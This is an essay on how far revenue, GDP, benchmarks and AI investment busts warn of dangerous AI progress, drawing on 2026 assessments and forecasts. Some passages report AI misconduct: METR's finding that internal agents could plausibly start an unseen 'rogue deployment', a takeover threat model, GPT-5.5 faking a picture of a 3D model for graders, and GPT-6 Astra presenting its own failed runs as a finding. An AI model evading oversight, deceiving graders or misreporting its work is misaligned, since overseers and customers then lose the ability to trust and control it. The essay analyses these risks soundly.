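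The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

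A doubling implies a much larger change in how quickly researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
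3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, close to her result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyzed the tests, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, AI alone made progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

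The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", nevertheless moved its forecasts considerably earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

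METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change, so these forecasts don't independently confirm that assessment. Revenue had much less influence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had added AI revenue to their methods in August, after Anthropic's surge, but their forecast dates moved only slightly.

### Models that companies keep back

The acceleration METR found is clear only when the data include unreleased models, which customers can't buy. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model.

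A developer might withhold a model because it is unsafe, because rivals could learn from it, or because the developer's own researchers need the chips. Kokotajlo imagined a cold war in which governments hoard most of the world's best AI research. GDP could then stay flat even though the technology to speed up its growth already existed.

Internal use can also be dangerous before it leads to a better model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment for which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human knowing.

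Companies can disclose such risks long before the risks show up in their accounts. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

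### Harmful abilities that earn little

Some dangerous abilities have no legal market. For example, an unreleased model might find a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet, and its developer might tell only the government.

A criminal or a spy agency would pay a lot to learn of a weakness in a code, but a developer that keeps the discovery secret earns nothing from it. Useful and harmful abilities partly overlap, however. The mathematical skill that finds such a weakness can also help with engineering or finance, and customers will pay for that.

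AI can also become dangerous while it is still too expensive to add much to economic growth. Kokotajlo notes that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and that AI must become cheaper than people before it can replace them across the economy. But a political faction might need only one very capable AI, even if it cost $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's run rate.

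### Rules and slow organizations

Regulation can keep AI out of large parts of the economy without limiting what it can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has suggested that regulation might hold back AI's economic effects until a system is powerful enough to get around it. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* mentions housing and medicine as industries where governments might prevent innovation. For example, if an AI designed a cheaper apartment block in an afternoon, the builder would still have to wait months for a permit.

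Organizations that are slow to change also delay AI's effect on GDP, as they did with electricity, but an AI developer can give a new model to its own researchers the day it works. Rules on how customers use AI therefore delay GDP growth more than they delay the developer's internal research. These rules can also delay revenue, which would leave the developer with less money for chips, so strict regulation may slow the danger somewhat while making it harder to see in economic data.

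### The case that broad automation comes first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect AI to take over ordinary work across the economy before it can fully take over research. If so, the public would see waves of job losses and rising output well before any explosive technological progress.

US labor productivity rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth, to private and public research, and about half to workers having more capital. Employers also spend around 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. A company that wants to make money from AI therefore has more reason to automate ordinary jobs than research.

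Research jobs are also harder to automate than they look. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The rest included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. An AI able to do all 14 could probably do most other jobs as well.

Their last argument concerns AI research, where the work is mostly on computers. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a huge number of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually get in each other's way. How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. If labor and computing matter equally at the start and the elasticity is 0.7, then:

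research speed = (½ × labor^−0.43 + ½ × computing^−0.43)^−2.33

Labor, computing and speed all start at 1. With computing fixed, the part in brackets cannot fall below ½, so research can become at most about five times as fast. The table compares this with an elasticity of 1, the assumption behind Cotra's calculation.

| Research labor | Speed if elasticity is 1 | Speed if elasticity is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
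| 10 times as much | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 times |

Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. If it is 0.7, developers would need many more chips to keep progress accelerating, which would require a larger chip industry and wider use of AI throughout the economy. Revenue and capital expenditure would then rise before the most dangerous stage.

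### Does the broad-automation case fit 2026?

They were right that AI companies would earn their revenue from ordinary work, mainly for businesses. But the disruption they expected has not come first. In early 2026 almost all US firms still reported no change in employment from AI, and by October research at Anthropic was apparently going twice as fast. The argument about medical scientists may still be correct, since faster research at an AI laboratory doesn't prove anything about work with tissue samples.

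We also can't tell from the speed-up at Anthropic whether a shortage of chips will stop it. Cotra estimates that algorithms improved two to three times as fast with perhaps ten times the labor. Both models in the table give a result in or near that range, and they differ widely only with much more labor. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an early limit. However, Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

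Other researchers still see large gaps in what the agents can do. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but fell short on the research itself. If AI makes half of a project a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, the whole project still takes just over half as long as before. In October, researchers at Epoch AI also concluded that AI can't yet automate AI research.

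Long-range forecasts differ widely. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median forecast of about 20 years for automating all remote work. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may be able to do all remote work before 2028.

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where AI's economic value will come from, AI could become dangerous before economic statistics give any warning. If research supplied only 5% of that value, it could still produce a model that escapes human control before the other 95% appeared in the statistics. Their argument is a reason to doubt a sudden danger only if a lack of chips or physical equipment slows the research.

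### How many months of warning?

In month 0 of this example, a developer starts using an AI that can do most of its research, and it releases the AI in month 4. A surge in revenue becomes clear four months after the release, as it did after Opus 4.5. GDP growth starts to rise two years after the release, but people don't believe the rise until they have seen four quarters of faster growth, and the figures take another month to be published. An outside assessment like METR's takes three months.

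In the fast case, the point of no return comes in month 10, within the range Christiano gave. In the slow case, chip shortages delay it until month 60, the same as Davidson's median of five years for research tasks.

| Signal | Clear by | Warning in the fast case | Warning in the slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Month 3 | 7 months | 57 months |
| Revenue | Month 8 | 2 months | 52 months |
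| GDP | Month 41 | None (31 months late) | 19 months |

In the fast case, a funder who needs 4 months to move a research team would have time to act on the assessment, but not if they waited for the revenue signal. A legislature that needs 14 months would be too late whichever signal it used. In the slow case, both could wait for the GDP signal and still act in time, although the legislature would have only 5 months to spare.

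With these delays, a legislature that waits for revenue data has enough time to act only if the point of no return comes at least 22 months after internal use begins. If it waits for GDP data, it needs at least 55 months. Each month the developer delays release shortens both warnings by a month, so a release in month 6 instead of month 4 would eliminate the warning from revenue in the fast case.

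The example understates revenue's value as a signal because it leaves out sales of earlier, weaker models, which can also give warning. Anthropic's revenue surge was clear in April 2026, seven months before METR published its assessment, but it was much harder to interpret than the assessment. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total revenue growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

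## What do economic figures show that capability tests miss?

Economic figures can show whether AI is reliable enough for people to build their work around it, which most capability tests measure badly. These figures help in judging harms that arise only once many organizations use AI, but much less in judging harms that a single capable system could cause.

### What a paying customer finds out

A typical test gives a model one clear instruction and all the files it needs, then grades the result. Even tests designed to resemble paid work do this. Brand and Burnham reviewed three of these in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and found that none lets the model ask a question or respond to feedback. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that developers can also train a model for a particular test.

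Customers give AI longer tasks and vaguer instructions than capability tests do, and they lose money when it gets something wrong. A company that renews its contract after a year has had a year of results to check. The best argument for economic evidence is that satisfying thousands of paying customers is much harder than doing well on a published test.

Customers also have to pay people to review the AI's work. Suppose someone gives a task to an AI, checks the result, and does the whole task again if the AI has failed. The AI saves time only if:

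success rate > time to check the result ÷ time to do the task without AI

In this invented example, a job has 20 steps and takes a person eight hours. Checking the AI's version takes three hours, and one wrong step ruins the job.

| Model | Success on one step | Success on all 20 steps | Person's average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 36% | 8.1 hours |
| New | 99% | 82% | 4.5 hours |

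A test of single steps would show an improvement of only four percentage points, but sales could surge because the old model wastes the customer's time and the new one cuts the work almost in half. Sales could also surge because the developer cut its price or made the results easier to check, so sales alone wouldn't be enough to identify the cause.

### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of AI on real work. In this randomized trial, 16 programmers were asked to complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them faster, overestimating its effect by an average of 40 percentage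 points.

This result is a problem for anyone relying on test scores, but it also weakens the case for treating paying customers as evidence that a tool is useful. People can like a tool that slows them down, so a renewal shows only that the customer believes the product is worth the money.

Newer estimates suggest that AI now speeds programmers up, reversing the slowdown found in the first trial. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten who had been in the first trial and 4% for the newcomers, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a small slowdown. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a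 lot.

The true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Turning down paid work to keep using AI is a kind of economic evidence, but the first trial is a reason to check the programmers' judgment before accepting it.

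METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One explanation is that AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a spreadsheet would have been enough. An AI company earns as much from the dashboard as from something important, so revenue probably tracks the amount of work more closely than its value.

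### Freelance projects and office work

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test that uses 240 freelance projects clients have already paid for, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The professionals earned more than $140,000 in total and took an average of 29 hours per project. An AI gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

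When the index came out, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 15.8% in less than a year. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the latest figure, 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The first result is now too out of date to cite as proof that AI can't do paid work.

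OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on office work. Experts from 44 occupations wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average and include preparing a quote for a customer. Other experts compare the AI's work with a person's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional on 74% of tasks. Epoch AI noted that models had reached this level soon after the test appeared, yet AI's economic effects remained small.

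Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong and colleagues graded the results against the standard the organization expects of employees, and the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing an employee.

| Study | What the AI has to do | Early result | Latest result |
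|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' trials | Help programmers with their own tasks | Tasks took 19% longer (early 2025) | Tasks took 4–18% less time (late 2025), probably an underestimate |
| Remote Labor Index | Finish a freelance project as well as a professional | 2.5% of projects | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Match or beat an expert on an office task | Below the experts' level | 74% of tasks (February 2026) |
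| Epoch AI's own work | Meet the standard for employees | Failed every task in a smaller trial (February 2026) | Best models still fell short (November 2026) |

The November result comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index.

In February 2026, the best models passed 74% of GDPval and 4% of the Remote Labor Index. A funder who had agreed to act when AI could do half of remote work would have had to act if they relied on GDPval, but not if they relied on the Remote Labor Index. Critics also dispute which work to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that tests shouldn't choose fields by their share of GDP, because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their own test covers 11 fields where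 they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and the top score is 19.3%.

The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on two cheaper ways of measuring progress. One is the time horizon, which assumes that AI is more likely to fail at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance work. Models can finish some jobs in minutes that take a person hours, but fail at quick ones such as transcribing music. The other is automated grading. An AI judge that had agreed with human judges about older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modeled in 3D. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model file, which a client would eventually do.

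But much of the advantage of economic figures is only over cheap tests. Careful tests can catch these problems too, and researchers can run them before customers sign contracts. The budget for Fable 5 was at most $150 per project, or $36,000 for all 240, plus the cost of the human judges.

### Does organizational change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

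A task is verifiable if someone can check the answer reliably, as a computer can check a formal proof. Developers can let a model practice such a task millions of times and reward it for correct answers. Hinchcliffe reports that a system of about 1,000 Anthropic agents took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In an open-ended task, part of the work is deciding what counts as a good answer. When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

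If AI can do only the verifiable part of a job, an employer has to reorganize the rest of the job around it and decide who checks the results. That could take years even if the models improve every month. Cost can also limit use. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

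Evidence from software suggests that adoption can rise quickly when models improve, even if organizations don't change. Customers took up coding agents within months, and the faster growth in ChatGPT Enterprise use is more likely due to better models than to organizational learning. Epoch AI has partly automated its basic charts, without redesigning the organization, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time.

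The rise in the Remote Labor Index also complicates a simple version of the distinction. Nobody has found a reliable automatic check for a ring design or an animated advertisement, yet models improved quickly at such projects. But these projects come with clear briefs, so the gap may persist mainly where the worker also has to decide what to do. Kapoor and his coauthors are probably right about hospitals and power companies, which are slow to change who is responsible for a decision, but their argument probably applies less to work that one person can hand to an AI without asking anyone.

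### Which harms depend on wide use?

Where organizations set the pace of AI adoption, some harms will arrive only as quickly as people put AI to use. For example, an AI that could mismanage a power grid causes no blackouts until a power company connects it to the grid. Other harms require only one capable system that someone misuses or that acts harmfully on its own.

| Harm | What has to happen first | Figures that suit it |
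|---|---|---|
| Accidents in infrastructure | Operators let AI control equipment | Sites where AI acts without approval, errors per decision |
| Job loss | AI becomes cheaper than workers and employers reorganize | Cost compared with wages, job cuts, intensity of use |
| Dependence | Organizations lose the staff or skills to manage without AI | Share of work that could continue if AI went down |
| Cyberattack | One attacker gets a capable model | Tests of hacking ability, the lag of open-weight models |
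| Help with a weapon | One group gets a capable model | Tests of the model without its safety filters |
| Takeover | One system has the ability and opportunity to escape control | Tests of independent action, access inside the developer |

Capability scores can greatly overstate how soon people will lose jobs. Robots can do physical tasks that make up 34% of US working hours, but a government that planned to retrain a third of its workforce would be decades early if Anthropic's price trend holds. Counts of actual job cuts measure the harm more directly. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, which is less than 0.1% of the US workforce. The count is rough because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace people with AI without saying so.

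Accidents depend on both use and reliability:

expected accidents = decisions left to AI × chance that a decision causes an accident

If a better model halves the chance of an accident per decision but operators leave it four times as many decisions, accidents double. A test would show only that the model had become safer. Deployment figures are even more necessary for tracking dependence on AI, which can grow without any accident and, at its most serious, becomes part of gradual disempowerment.

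For the other three harms, useful AI is often dangerous too, because an agent that can work reliably through a long job for a customer could do the same for a criminal. But AI can become dangerous well before it is useful enough to sell. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. Few customers would pay for it, since checking its work would take more time than it saved. But a hacker's program can detect immediately whether it has broken in, and 100 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

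The same arithmetic makes revenue somewhat more informative about AI takeover. An AI trying to escape its developer's control might get only a few attempts before somebody noticed, so it would need much of the reliability that customers pay for. Growing sales of agents that do long jobs without supervision are therefore a reason for concern. Weak sales provide little reassurance, because a developer may be keeping a better model for its own research.

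Safety measures can make sales lowest in the fields where a model's abilities are most dangerous. Kan and colleagues found that safety filters lowered the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by sometimes blocking work in cybersecurity and biology. Customers in those fields may buy less as a result, but the model still has the abilities, and someone who stole it could run it without the filters.

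Capability tests give enough warning of cybersecurity risks to act on without waiting for revenue figures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders would have roughly half a year after a dangerous result on a closed model before anyone could download something similar. In that time, a funder could move a research team, and a software company could fix many of the weaknesses in its products.

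Adoption affects how much damage one system can do. If thousands of companies give the same AI agent access to their email and payments, an attacker who finds a way to control it can reach all of them at once. Capability tests are better for judging when such an attack becomes possible, but estimating the damage requires knowing how many companies use the agent and what they allow it to do.

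## Would a collapse in AI investment mean less risk of catastrophe?

An investment bust is a sharp, lasting fall in AI share prices, funding and capital expenditure. It would probably delay the most capable AI systems, but whether it would make a catastrophe less likely depends on what people did with the extra time.

A bust would have direct effects, such as leaving developers with fewer chips. It might also be evidence of something that was already true, such as AI models having stopped improving. The effects and the evidence need separate estimates, because a bust can slow AI down a lot without being evidence that AI was less capable than people thought.

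### What a bust would reveal

We can learn little about AI from investors selling AI shares because interest rates have risen, but much more if they sell because new models are no better than old ones.

In this invented example, someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI is near, meaning it would arrive within three years if investment continued. They then estimate how likely each kind of bust is if dangerous AI is near, and how likely it is if dangerous AI is far.

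| Cause of the bust | Chance if danger is near | Chance if danger is far | Likelihood ratio | New chance that danger is near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High interest rates or debt | 10% | 10% | 1 | 20% |
| Weak revenue, though models keep improving | 6% | 9% | 0.67 | 14% |
| Models stop improving | 1% | 8% | 0.125 | 3% |
| One of these, but nobody knows which | 17% | 27% | 0.63 | 14% |

These estimates include only what we would learn about AI from the bust. Suppose the bust also reduces computing power enough to delay dangerous AI beyond three years in a third of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then. After a bust caused by debt, the chance of dangerous AI within three years would then fall from 20% to about 13%, even though we would have learned nothing about AI from the bust.

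If models have stopped improving, most of the evidence for that should come from testing them. Someone who had watched test scores stay flat for a year would already have lowered their estimate of the risk, and shouldn't lower it much further when share prices fell.

Some forum writers go further and argue that investors are paying for productivity gains that language models can't deliver, so a bust would show that human-level AI was never close. But at least one of them also says that investors are betting on ordinary software, not on human-level AI. In that case, a bust would mostly show that the software had earned less than expected. A commenter added that if a collapse in investment is evidence that human-level AI is far away, a boom must be evidence that it is near. The writers made their case in late 2025, before Anthropic's revenue surged, but a bust in which models stopped improving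 and customers cancelled would still support it.

### Financial strain in 2026

The big cloud companies used to pay for data centers out of the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from spring 2023 to early 2026. Their operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and their capital expenditure by about 70%. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was reaching it, but Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

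If both trends continued for a year after capital expenditure overtook operating cash flow, capital expenditure would be 38% higher than operating cash flow. The companies would have to fund more than a quarter of it by borrowing, selling shares or using savings.

The five companies have already started raising money from outside. According to the data company FactSet (2026), new debt rose from 9% of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion by selling shares, though it set aside $40 billion of that mainly for taxes on employees' share awards. The five companies had also signed about $820 billion of leases that did not yet count as debts in their accounts. 文馨 reports that an analyst at the rating agency S&P suspects there are further hidden debts, because big companies have in effect guaranteed the borrowing of smaller ones.

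金融界 reports that between August and November 2026, analysts doubled their forecast of the five companies' combined net debt in fiscal 2028, from $141 billion to $285 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 40% of the $2.5 trillion in contracted sales that four of these companies have yet to deliver. If the two developers couldn't pay, the cloud companies would lose much of the income they are counting on to justify their data centers. Lenders might then charge them higher interest, and they would build fewer data centers.

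Most of the cloud companies could survive this. FactSet found that four of the five had total debt of about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. The exception is Oracle, whose credit rating S&P cut in July to one step above speculative grade. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that companies are investing more intensively than in the dot-com boom, but that their finances are not yet as fragile. It also says that earlier investment booms ended when companies cut back because the expected return on the next project no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. Higher interest rates could therefore end this boom even if AI kept improving.

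### The fall in Chinese AI shares

AI shares have already crashed in China. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) reports that the STAR 50, an index of Chinese AI and chip companies, fell by 40% in less than four months to late October 2026, wiping out about $480 billion. Shares in the chipmakers MetaX and Moore Threads halved. Even after the fall, the index stood at around 100 times its companies' past annual earnings, compared with about 30 for the Nasdaq 100 in the United States.

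The fall had no obvious trigger. Investors worried about demand for AI, but traders also blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centers. Most of these explanations have little to do with how capable Chinese models are, so the fall was weak evidence about AI progress.

Part of the fall soon reversed. The STAR 50 rose by 22.5% in November, according to 金融界's *11月全球资产极致分化！科创50狂飙22.5%，美股芯片“滑铁卢”* (2026), which would still leave it roughly a quarter below its peak. Government support may have helped. Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026) reports that on November 27, when a broader index of the same market jumped 14%, China's cabinet called for state-backed funds to do more to steady share prices. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) offers another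 explanation, that investors expected tighter US export restrictions to push Chinese developers toward domestic chips.

It is too early to tell whether the crash slowed Chinese AI development, because developers had already paid for much of the work behind any model released by the end of 2026. The crash made it harder for technology companies to raise money by selling shares, but it may have had little effect on Chinese developers, because several of the leading ones belong to or are backed by large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. A better test will be whether the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, are still only six or seven months behind the best closed models in mid-2027.

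### How much would less computing delay AI?

The most detailed estimate comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two parts:

1. An AI's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing. Better algorithms may get harder to find over time.

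From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates. Given those trends, the model implies that:

future growth of time horizon = future growth of computing × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of computing)

Growth here means the exponential rate. If a developer's computing has been quadrupling every year, halving the growth rate means computing doubles every year instead, and time horizons then take twice as long to double.

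Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection that its spending on computing would grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. They compared the result with what would happen if the past trend continued.

| Length of task and success rate | Delay |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% | 7 years |

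Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. In a version of the model where extra computing gradually becomes less useful, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two. OpenAI expected its computing to keep growing throughout, so none of these results describes a bust, and a real collapse could cause longer delays.

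The evidence for the model is limited. The model predicts a steady relationship between training compute and time horizon among AI models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a good fit, with some leveling off among the largest models. But they estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly.

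A more serious weakness is the model's assumption that computing, not labor, limits research on algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. When human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth of computing still slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But that calculation doesn't allow for AI doing the research.

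### Does the old trend fit 2026?

The baseline is already out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the trend, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Starting from OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes, that pace would have reached one working week in mid-2028. Leading models got there by November 2026, about a year and a half early. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month around mid-2027, before the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues expected to delay it has even begun. (METR's measurements are less reliable at these lengths, so the dates are rough.)

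The faster trend also does not fit the model well. OpenAI's computing and its models' time horizons previously grew at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means time horizons grow tenfold a year, so under the model, computing should now be growing about tenfold too. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was only about fourfold, and METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that AI has begun to do much of the research, which the model leaves out. In its 2025 paper, METR expected this to happen once time horizons reached tens of hours.

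A shortage of chips would still matter if AI researchers need them for experiments. The next table applies the same proportional rule to the current pace, starting from a 40-hour horizon. It counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

| Growth of computing | Horizon doubles every | Time until one month | Time until one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at today's rate | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
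| Half today's rate | 7.2 months | 15 months | 41 months |
| A quarter of today's rate | 14.4 months | 30 months | 81 months |

Halving the growth of computing would delay AI's ability to do one-month tasks by only about seven months, and one-year tasks by less than two years. The delays would be shorter if AI can keep improving algorithms with existing chips.

They would also start late. Todd points out that past investment has already determined much of the next few years' growth in computing power, so cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect. By then, new advances could have persuaded investors to return. But a bust that began with developers unable to pay their bills could slow research sooner, because a developer can cut its training budget much faster than a cloud company can cancel a half-finished data center.

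### Who would have the chips and the researchers?

A bust would change who develops AI as well as how fast they do it.

Chips still work after their owner goes bankrupt. A commenter on *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* expects that cloud companies would have too much capacity and computing would become cheap. For example, a research team with $10 million can rent 5 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, but 20 million if the price falls to 50 cents. Safety researchers could run experiments they can't afford today, but careless start-ups and criminal groups could also afford more computing.

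The post raises the worry that researchers with cheap chips and no more pressure to release products might explore new designs that need much less computing. A breakthrough of that kind would make future spending on chips a worse guide to danger.

Other researchers might leave the field, and fewer students would enter it. One commenter describes a spiral that could follow, in which models improve slowly, investors stop paying, developers cut costs, and models improve even more slowly. The delay that Todd describes makes this spiral less likely, because computing power would keep growing for a while after investors lost interest.

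Large companies would probably buy developers that ran out of money. Commenters on the post suggest that Microsoft could absorb OpenAI, and that Google has enough money to continue by itself. Having fewer developers would reduce the pressure to release a model before a rival did, and regulators would have fewer companies to watch. But the buyer might care less about safety than the company it bought, and one company or government could end up controlling most of the best AI.

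A government might also rescue a developer because its models had become important to the armed forces. In return, it could demand stricter safety testing or more work on weapons.

Safety budgets could fall by more than spending on AI itself. A developer short of cash has reason to protect the teams that bring in revenue, and many donors to independent safety research have much of their wealth in AI companies. If a donor's shares lose half their value, grants might halve while the remaining developers continue at nearly full speed.

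### Would a bust help China?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how a crash could shift the lead to another country. American companies would lay off skilled staff, raise prices and depend more on defense contracts. Chinese developers have more varied funding, including state investment, and concentrate on cheap models that anyone can adapt. They could win the customers that American companies no longer served, particularly in developing countries. Once a country had built Chinese AI into its infrastructure, switching suppliers would be expensive.

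Chatham House also expects the two countries' rules to diverge further, which would make an international safety agreement harder to reach. That could raise the risk of catastrophe even if AI progressed more slowly.

The scenario started from the claim that language models were reaching a plateau, but progress in 2026 has made that claim outdated. When a crash came, Chinese AI shares fell much further than American ones. The argument about markets could still hold after a crash caused by debt, but a Chinese company could gain a larger share of customers without leading in capability. It could supply cheap chatbots to half the world while the most dangerous models remained in American data centers.

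### What happened after earlier busts

In two famous busts, investors lost a great deal of money on technologies that worked and kept spreading afterward. Funding for AI research has collapsed before, mainly because the technology disappointed.

| Bust | What collapsed | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| British railway mania | Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value from 1845 to 1850 | The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850 |
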